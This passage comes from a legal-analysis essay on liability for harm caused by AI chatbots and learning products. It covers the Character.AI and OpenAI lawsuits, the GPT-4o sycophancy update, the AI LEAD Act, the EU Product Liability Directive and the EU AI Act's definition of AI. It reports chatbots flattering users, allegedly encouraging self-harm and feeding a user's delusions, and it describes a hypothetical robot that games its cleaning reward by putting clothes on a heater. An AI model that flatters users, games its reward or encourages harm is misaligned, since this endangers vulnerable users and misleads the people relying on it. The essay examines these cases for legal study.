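Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025. The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and earlier plaintiffs who blamed deaths on Dungeons & Dragons or violent video games had lost on that ground.

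Conway distinguished the app from what its characters said. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

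This mostly avoids the question of who wrote the replies, because people at the company decided whether to check ages. The characters' mannerisms are harder to classify. Somebody must have built the ellipsis that made a character seem to be typing. The order describes the characters as "programmed" to stammer and say "Uhm" and "Heh", but these habits may well have come from training on human dialogue. If they did, they are partly design and partly expression.

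Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that a better design would have saved her son. Even a perfect age check would have admitted a 14-year-old to an app for ages 12 and over, so she would have needed to show that the company should have set a higher minimum age or given teenagers a tamer version.

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the characters' output as speech. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

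Conway borrowed her reasoning from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett thought that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the platform's own expressive choice. But she asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to work out which ones those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

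The specification claim therefore also matters to the constitutional argument. If someone at the company chose the words, the company has a better claim to free speech but a weaker excuse for the harm. If nobody chose them, the reverse is true. This makes it awkward to argue in the same case that the replies were protected expression and that nobody chose the words. A defendant can partly avoid this problem by relying on its users' rights, since a reader may have a right to read something whatever its origin.

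FIRE, a free-speech group, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway performed "only a cursory analysis" of an argument that has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the ruling to encourage more suits. He thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". FIRE is right that the speech ruling was brief, but Conway had postponed the question. She had some reason to postpone it, since the defendants had mostly listed other protected media without explaining what the characters had in common with them.

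Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires intention or recklessness. She found the alleged conduct not outrageous enough and not directed at Garcia herself, so she did not reach anyone's state of mind. Knowledge mattered more to the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia supported that claim with Google's internal reports about LaMDA's dangers, and Conway thought they could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Like the lockout records in *Benavides*, the reports are evidence of what people knew.

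Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its app was defective. By June, more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT had cut him off from the people he loved and become his "suicide coach". Part of their argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), is that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

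OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse is a standard defence in product cases, but it is weak where the manufacturer should have expected the misuse. A company that offers sympathetic conversation at any hour should expect unhappy teenagers to confide in its chatbot.

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve such cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of the newest, brought by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The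 father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and later romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. It seems very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI planned such behaviour.

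OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, as Character Technologies argued about its own chatbot. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters for strict liability but less for the families' other claims, because service providers can be negligent too.

Two other rulings from April 2026 also left the question of defect open. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, despite a parallel suit in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a further hearing, after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her and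 that he had used it to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). A company that has received a complaint about a particular user can no longer say that it knew only about users in general.

State governments have mostly taken a different route. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. They rely on consumer protection laws and also allege a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Under that theory, the states can largely ignore how the chatbot produced a reply. They need to compare what the company told parents,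 in advertisements written by people, with what its product did.

The states go further when they discuss sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree. They treat it as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent, which is the intent claim. Florida's lawyers switch between the claims in a single passage of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). They correctly explain that training adjusts the parameters that set ChatGPT's behaviour, but five paragraphs later they allege that OpenAI "programmed" it to keep improving its imitation of a person. Their argument is stronger when they can attribute choices to people, such as the decision to switch on ChatGPT's memory feature by default, or the features that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly approved himself. Florida is also suing Altman personally.

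The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman pointed to the company's parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

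### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of one sycophantic model, shows how people can cause such behaviour without choosing it. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and endorsed reckless decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

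OpenAI had added a new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the score the model receives for each answer in training. It had also made other changes that each looked helpful on their own. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and training compares two replies. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for likely thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score makes up 40% of the total, the candid reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. This happens whenever the thumbs-up score makes up more than a third of the total. An engineer who raises its share from 30% to 40% may think of this as listening to users more.

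No one at OpenAI specified flattery, and a company that wanted it would not have withdrawn the update within days. But people chose the signal and its weight, and people decided to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releases, and it later said that releasing the model had been the wrong call.

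This is a fairly good example of negligence but a poor example of deliberate manipulation. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, had reported in 2023 that people rating answers sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a correct one, so a developer that trained on users' approval had reason to look for the problem. However, the update cannot explain every suit, because Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it.

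### What a developer has to foresee

A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised free speech, and a widow whose husband died in the shooting has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

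The argument about knowledge is plausible if it means that no employee knew of this man's plan. OpenAI's computers processed whatever he typed, but a computer also processed the reinstatement of Bockhorst's insurance, and the court in that case relied on what the claims staff knew. OpenAI would find it much harder to deny that it *should* have expected some user to plan violence with its chatbot.

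Karnow thought in 1996 that foreseeability would stop working for software like this. Every accident has countless causes, and courts pick out the one that matters partly by asking what a reasonable person would have expected. That depends on a shared sense of how things normally go wrong. People have one for ladders and lorries, but Karnow doubted that they could form one for programs that adapt and interact in ways nobody has seen before. (He later became a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court, where the OpenAI cases are now pending.)

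He was right about the first time something happens, as the insecure-code experiments showed. But people have fairly quickly formed a shared sense of how chatbots go wrong. A developer can hardly call the next case unimaginable after dozens of lawsuits about delusions and self-harm, and after OpenAI's public explanation of how it trained a model to flatter.

Another, older answer to Karnow is that a defendant need foresee only the general kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

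Conway's ruling on negligence in *Garcia* fits this approach. In Florida, a person whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" has a duty to reduce the risk or protect people from it, if he is in a position to control it. Conway, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida, found that Garcia had alleged enough to support such a duty, because she claimed that the defendants knew of the dangers and released the app anyway. Conway did not ask whether anyone could have predicted what the Daenerys chatbot would write on 28 February. On this view, a developer's inability to predict a particular reply is no defence, and may be a reason for more care.

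Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that a chatbot playing a fictional queen would ask a boy in Florida to come home. But if a developer only had to foresee that a chatbot would eventually write something that hurt somebody, as anyone could, negligence would be close to strict liability. A court could sensibly describe the harm just specifically enough that a developer could have tested for it. "A lonely teenager becomes attached to a character and talks about dying" meets that standard, since a company can have testers play that teenager before it releases the app.

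The Florida State case is nevertheless harder because another person deliberately committed the crime. Courts are often reluctant to hold a defendant liable for someone else's murder unless that kind of crime was foreseeable, and they seldom impose a duty to warn strangers about a danger the defendant did not know about. A plaintiff would have a stronger claim based on what ChatGPT wrote to the gunman than on OpenAI's failure to report him.

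In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that courts mostly stop asking what the developer foresaw and instead compare the machine's act with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. If a manufacturer can show that its machine is generally safer than a reasonable person, it would be liable only when the machine does something that would be negligent in a person. Otherwise ordinary strict liability would still apply. Abbott wanted to reward companies for replacing dangerous human drivers with safer software, and he expected that people might one day have to meet the machine's standard.

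Like Lord Mance's test in *Quoine*, this has the advantage that a court need not look inside the system or find out who chose what. The man with epilepsy could ask whether a reasonable person would have congratulated him. It is harder to decide which kind of person to compare the chatbot with. A pharmacist would have been alarmed, but a friend in a bar might well have said much the same as the chatbot. Every driver must meet the same standard, whereas a chatbot may act as a doctor, a tutor and an imaginary girlfriend within the same hour. A court could hold the developer to its own advertising. As the Florida Attorney General points out, Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and experts ought to know about epilepsy drugs.

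### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring a new federal claim when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Developers could be liable for careless design and missing warnings, and strictly liable for systems that are defective and unreasonably dangerous. Deployers could also be liable in some cases, such as after substantially modifying a system.

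The supporters' case is mainly about incentives. Durbin said that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to develop AI "with safety in mind", and several groups that endorsed the bill compared it with the legal protection that social media companies had enjoyed for years. Two of the endorsers, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, also represent families suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in the bill. Bria, an AI company, also backed it, but its chief strategist thought the bill would be most useful for setting clear standards in advance rather than punishing companies afterwards.

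Critics of AI liability object first to the cost. Goldman's worry that plaintiffs' lawyers could overwhelm the industry applies at least as much to a national law as to one ruling in Florida. Large companies can insure themselves or settle, but a small developer might not survive one trial. A developer who publishes a downloadable model also can't control how other people alter it. The bill's treatment of modifications helps such a developer only if a court can separate harm caused by the original training from harm caused by the alteration, and fine-tuning can make that very difficult.

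The second objection is constitutional. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, as Character Technologies argued, Congress cannot remove the protection by calling the chatbot a product. Judges could limit the conflict by following Conway and allowing claims about features such as age checks while excluding claims about ideas. But the reply to the man with epilepsy was harmful because of its content, so a claim over it would probably be excluded.

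Classifying chatbots as products also would not settle what a jury should count as a defect. Hawley asked why AI should be any different from a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. The fault is obvious when a toy car breaks, but the chatbot that congratulated the man had not broken, and his lawyer would still have to choose among the same three tests. The European Union has gone further by writing rules for products that keep learning after they are sold.

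## The EU Product Liability Directive and products that learn

Those rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. A directive is an EU law that member states have to carry over into their own national laws. This one covers products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old directive kept only products released before that date, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The EU has since corrected the error, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith.

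### A product finished at the factory gate

The 1985 directive already imposed strict liability, but it suited machines whose behaviour was fixed in advance. Courts judged whether a product was safe when the manufacturer released it, and the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later.

That is fair for a kettle, because the manufacturer can't do anything to it after selling it and the owner may have dropped it. But a product that keeps learning also keeps changing after it is sold. If it learns a dangerous behaviour in the owner's home, the manufacturer can argue that nobody programmed the behaviour and that it wasn't there to find when the product was released.

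It was also unclear whether software was a product. The 1985 directive defined products as movable things, plus electricity. Another law firm's guide, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), describes the old rules as written for a time when products were mostly physical and standalone.

### Software, information and the test for a defect

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Ordinary programs are products too, so a claimant doesn't have to show that the software is AI, which can be difficult under other laws. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

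Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin. If the man with epilepsy sued over his chatbot's congratulations, the developer would probably cite this ruling. He could reply that the column existed before anyone read it, whereas the chatbot's answer came from running a program, and that the European Union's legislators recognised that software can cause damage "through its execution". His argument seems slightly better, but the line between information and the running of software is about as hard to draw as Judge Conway's line between an app and the ideas expressed in it.

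Article 7 has one test for defectiveness instead of the three American ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. They compare the product with what the public is entitled to expect, so they can avoid deciding whether a machine that follows its own code is "working", a question that arose with Horizon.

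The legislators answered the old belief most directly in recital 32 of the directive's preamble. They wrote that a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour does harm. On this view, it doesn't matter that no one wrote or wanted the behaviour, because people decided to build a product that could develop it. Matthias had treated much the same fact as a reason the manufacturer could not be responsible.

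Recital 32 has less legal force than its wording suggests. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but don't bind them, and Article 7 makes learning only one factor among several. The legislators presented the recital as following from the public's legitimate expectation that manufacturers will design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, so an injured person probably still has to show that the product fell short of that expectation. Read literally, the recital would make a manufacturer pay whenever a product's unexpected behaviour caused harm, even if the product were a robot much safer than the person it replaced.

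### A robot that puts clothes on a heater

Suppose a woman in Munich buys a new household robot in January 2027. It keeps learning in her home, and its reward depends on how quickly it clears the floor. By July it has learned to clear clothes by putting them on top of an electric heater. One evening the heater switches on and the clothes catch fire. The fire burns her hands and destroys her sofa, her work laptop and a hard drive of family photographs. Other robots of the same model never learned to do this, because few homes have a heater at a convenient height.

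Article 6 lets her claim for her burns, the income she lost because of them, and any psychological harm that doctors recognise. She can also claim for the sofa and for the cost of recovering the photographs, unless she can restore them from a backup for free. She can't claim for the laptop if she used it only for work, or for any damage to the robot itself. Purely financial losses aren't covered either, so the executive in Matthias's lift example would have no claim under the directive.

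Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer would have argued that the robot was safe in January. Her lawyer could have replied that a robot able to learn such a habit was already defective when it left the factory. That argument was reasonable, but she would have had to prove a defect in a robot that had worked perfectly for months.

The new directive makes this much easier. If the manufacturer can still update the robot, Article 7 no longer requires the court to judge it by the standards of January. A warning in the manual to keep the robot away from heaters would not be enough, since the legislators wrote that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They also counted lapses of concentration as foreseeable use, which would have helped anyone suing Tesla over a driver like McGee.

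The manufacturer can still argue under Article 11 that the defect probably arose after release. But it loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, from a missing update needed to maintain safety, or from a substantial modification within its control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. Matthias's idea of control is much more demanding. The manufacturer in Munich could have changed the robot's software, even though it couldn't have predicted what this robot would do with her laundry.

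The result depends partly on who controls the software.

| Change to the example | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer can send updates but sends none | The manufacturer cannot argue that the defect arose later |
| The robot is never online and nobody can update it | The manufacturer can try that argument, but has a fair chance of losing |
| A shop retrains the robot without permission and resells it | The shop is liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial; the original manufacturer probably has a defence |
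| The manufacturer sends a fix in June and the owner carelessly fails to install it | The court may reduce or refuse compensation |
| The learning software came free from volunteers | The robot's manufacturer is liable for it, and the volunteers are not |

The robot that nobody can update is the most awkward case, because manufacturers might seem to have an incentive to give up the ability to repair their products. However, the legislators also treated software that the manufacturer supplied as within its control, and they specifically mentioned machine-learning algorithms. A court could therefore hold that an offline robot's learning stays within the manufacturer's control. It could also accept the older argument that a robot with no limits on what it may learn was defective from the start.

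The robot can even count as a new product because of what it learns. Claims normally expire ten years after release, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and the legislators accepted that an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification. If the robot learned a new and dangerous way of working in 2035, the manufacturer could face claims until 2045. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a change is substantial only if it makes the hazard different or greater and alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. A manufacturer could avoid the longer period by listing every conceivable change in its risk assessment, but anyone the robot injured could then use the list as evidence.

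### Proving what the robot did

The manufacturer may say that the woman's flatmate put the clothes on the heater. The robot's records for that evening would help, but the manufacturer has them. Sub-postmasters were in the same position with Fujitsu's error logs. Under Article 9, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

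The court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the fire. The legislators gave the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. They also wanted the presumption to apply where a product lacks legally required logging equipment. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect, as a fire would be here. The manufacturer may try to disprove any of these presumptions.

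Article 10(4) covers cases that remain unclear even after disclosure. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The legislators gave machine learning as an example of such complexity, and they didn't want claimants to have to explain an AI system's inner workings. A civil court can therefore presume that the robot was defective, unlike the English criminal courts, which presumed that Horizon was working correctly.

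A court that presumes both elements could be too generous to claimants. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the robot had learned the habit and, if it had, a 60% chance that the habit caused this fire. Each is likely, so the woman wins unless the manufacturer produces better evidence. But the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If many such cases reached court, most of those the manufacturer lost would involve fires its robots had not caused.

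Courts that decide each element on the balance of probabilities already have this problem, and manufacturers can reduce it by keeping better records. It is reasonable to accept the problem in order to help people who would otherwise have little chance of proving their case, but judges should be wary of presuming both elements on weak evidence.

The rule will also matter more in some countries than in others. German courts normally require something close to certainty, so "likely" is a much lower standard there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so if "likely" means more likely than not, Article 10(4) adds little. Reed Smith reported that Finland and Sweden had drafted a less demanding version of "excessive difficulties", which courts may find incompatible with the directive.

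### When nobody could have known

A manufacturer that loses all these arguments can still raise what is usually called the development risk defence. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

There is a decent case for this defence. If no available test could have revealed a danger, the threat of liability couldn't have made the manufacturer run one. It could only make the manufacturer insure its customers against unknown risks, which is hard to price and may be too much for a small company. The European Union's legislators kept the defence as part of a fair division of risk. But they also wrote that liability without fault was the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly, which is hard to reconcile with the defence. If neither the woman nor the manufacturer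 could have known about the danger, it isn't obvious why she should bear the loss when the manufacturer made money from the product.

The defence is particularly worrying for products that learn, because it might bring back the excuse that recital 32 was supposed to remove, that nobody expected the behaviour. If a household robot dried clothes on a heater, the manufacturer would say that nobody had seen a robot do this before, and it could cite the insecure-code experiments as a similar surprise. Learned systems often do new things, and a manufacturer could make the same argument the first time each one occurs.

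The best reply is that the manufacturer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that nobody predicted this fire. If the defect is that the robot learns without any limit on putting fabric on hot surfaces, an engineer could have found it in an afternoon by testing the robot with a heater and a basket of laundry. But this argument proves too much if the defect is defined too broadly. If the defect is merely the ability to develop unexpected behaviour, everyone knows about it and the defence could never succeed for a learning product, even though the legislators could have excluded such products from the defence and did not. The sensible middle course is to ask whether tests available at the time would have exposed this kind of habit.

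Courts apply an objective standard based on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer gains nothing by failing to read the research or run tests. This avoids the incentive not to test that the *Quoine* rule could create. The meaning of "accessible" could still cause disputes. In a 1997 case about the British version of the defence, the Court of Justice's adviser suggested that a manufacturer need not know of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Today the inaccessible research is more likely to be a rival company's unpublished safety tests. The woman's lawyer would struggle to blame the manufacturer for not knowing about those, but the manufacturer's own unpublished tests would defeat the defence if they had revealed the defect.

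Suppose a product is released in January, when nobody could have discovered its defect, and in March a university publishes a test that exposes it. Under the 1985 directive the defence would have succeeded, because only knowledge at the time of release counted. The new directive refers to knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". On the better reading, a manufacturer that could have sent a fix after March cannot use the defence. A manufacturer might argue that "or" lets it choose January, but that would defeat the purpose of the change, and the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control.

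If the danger could not have been discovered before the fire, the woman might well lose in Munich but would have a better chance in Helsinki. Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that exclude the defence and add exclusions for particular kinds of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes the defence entirely, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A country worried about household robots could therefore propose an exclusion for them, which seems better than asking judges to interpret the defence so narrowly that it never applies.

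### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive covers only manufacturers, importers and certain others in the supply chain, and it compensates only natural persons. A hotel that uses the robot around its guests does not become a manufacturer by doing so. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser does not become ChatGPT's manufacturer but remains liable under the ordinary rules for mistakes in the letters.

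Those rules mostly require fault, and fault is hard to connect with a learned system's output. Even if a guest proves that the hotel ignored the robot's instructions, she may be unable to show that this carelessness made the robot do what it did. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal wouldn't have created strict liability.

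The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). National fault law therefore remains much as it was. It still governs claims against deployers, and claimants would usually have to rely on it for compensation for financial loss or discrimination, though other EU laws may help. The new product rules would not help the refused borrower in the loan example, and whether she could prove her case might depend on which country she lived in.

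In October 2026 some members of the European Parliament asked for the withdrawn proposal to be revived. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made a similar argument about autonomous AI agents earlier that month.

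Kokalari and Virkkunen were answering a somewhat different question. The AI Act lets regulators demand precautions and fine companies, but it doesn't compensate the people those companies injure. It helps them indirectly, because a product that breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety rules can be presumed defective. That help will come late because the EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Van Sparrentak also makes a good point about testing. A developer can escape product liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and a company has no claim under the directive anyway if a test system damages its computers.

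### Which countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. Reed Smith counted three that had finished by August. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The table combines Reed Smith's count with the later news from Germany and Austria.

| Stage | Member states |
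|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law since August | Austria |
| First steps by August | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress by August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Reed Smith expected the Dutch and Slovak parliaments to act in the autumn. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

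Delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. If the same robot started a fire in Vienna before Austria passed its law, the woman would have to sue under the Austrian statute of 1988. Judges would have to interpret that statute in line with the new directive as far as the statute's wording allowed. That might let them treat software as a product, but it probably wouldn't let them create the new presumptions. If she lost for that reason, she could try suing Austria for the delay.

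## How the OECD and the EU AI Act define AI

Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the EU's AI Act applies mostly to AI systems, so legislators had to decide which programs count as AI. They described the programs they wanted to leave out using a version of the belief that a machine only does what it was programmed to do.

### Objectives that people define

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on a definition of AI that many governments later copied. It described AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress used nearly the same words in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and they are now in the U.S. Code's *§ 9401. Definitions* (2024).

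Under the 2019 wording, people set the goal but need not write the behaviour that achieves it, which is already a weaker claim than Lovelace's. Wiener's factory owner fits this wording, since he chose to maximise output but did not choose to go bankrupt. The definition therefore left out the specification claim but kept part of the intent claim, because whatever the system did, it was pursuing a goal that a person had chosen.

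In November 2023 the OECD's members removed "human-defined" from their definition of AI. Under the new wording, a system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. In explaining the changes, the OECD wrote that a developer may program an objective directly, but some systems are "capable of learning new objectives". One of its examples was ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

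Its other example was a self-driving system whose developers program it to obey traffic rules, although the system doesn't "know" that the objective is to protect lives. In that case, someone wanted to protect lives but didn't write that aim into the software. ChatGPT, by contrast, may pick up an aim that nobody had, such as flattering users, which OpenAI accidentally trained GPT-4o to do. The word "implicit" covers both cases, but only the second is a good reason to delete "human-defined". A court trying to work out what a developer wanted would need to separate them.

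The OECD uses "infers" to describe a computation. It explained that an image-recognition network infers by passing the pixels of a picture through a long algebraic expression of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations. The OECD therefore kept the causal claim but dropped the idea that people define every objective. But almost any program computes outputs from inputs, and the EU wanted a definition that excluded most ordinary software.

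### From a list of techniques to Article 3(1)

The European Commission's 2021 proposal first defined AI using a list of techniques. As Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) summarises it, the proposal covered software that pursued human-defined objectives and that developers had built with at least one listed technique. The list included machine learning, expert systems and a third group, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reproduced as "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Developers could easily check whether they had used a listed technique, and the Commission could update the list as technology changed. But the third group was so broad that a great deal of ordinary statistical software would have counted as AI.

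The legislators dropped the list and adopted most of the OECD's new wording. Article 3(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element. The Commission approved the guidelines in draft that February and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means.

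*Autonomy* means some independence from human involvement. The Commission thinks a system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no person "explicitly and exactly specified". Lovelace's program for the Bernoulli numbers would qualify, since she knew the procedure but not the answers. The autonomy requirement therefore excludes little except machines that people operate entirely by hand.

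*Adaptiveness* means that the system can keep learning in use, as the household robot did in the previous section. The Act says only that an AI system "may" be adaptive, so a chatbot whose stored values never change after release can still count as one.

*Objectives* are the goals of the system's own tasks. The Commission distinguishes them from the system's "intended purpose", the use its developer has in mind. The Act relies mostly on the intended purpose to decide which AI systems are high-risk, but does not use it to decide whether a system counts as AI.

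A company's intentions for a chatbot are hard to establish when people can use it for almost anything, and the Commission has proposed inferring them from what the company publishes. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that a developer who markets a system as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would count as intending those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the advertising suggested otherwise. This is a sensible way to judge intent, because it relies on what people wrote about the product rather than what the product did.

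Whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on *inference*. The Commission reads the term as covering both how a system gets its method during development and how it produces outputs afterwards. Recital 12 in the Act's preamble names two routes to inference, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

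That exclusion is essentially the specification claim. Samuel had applied the claim to computers in general, but the legislators used it to mark off ordinary software, where people wrote all the rules. The exclusion separates the loan manager's rule from the fitted model much better than the Singapore judges' word "deterministic" does. But it is hard to reconcile with the second route to inference, because an expert system consists largely of rules that people wrote.

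### Four programs

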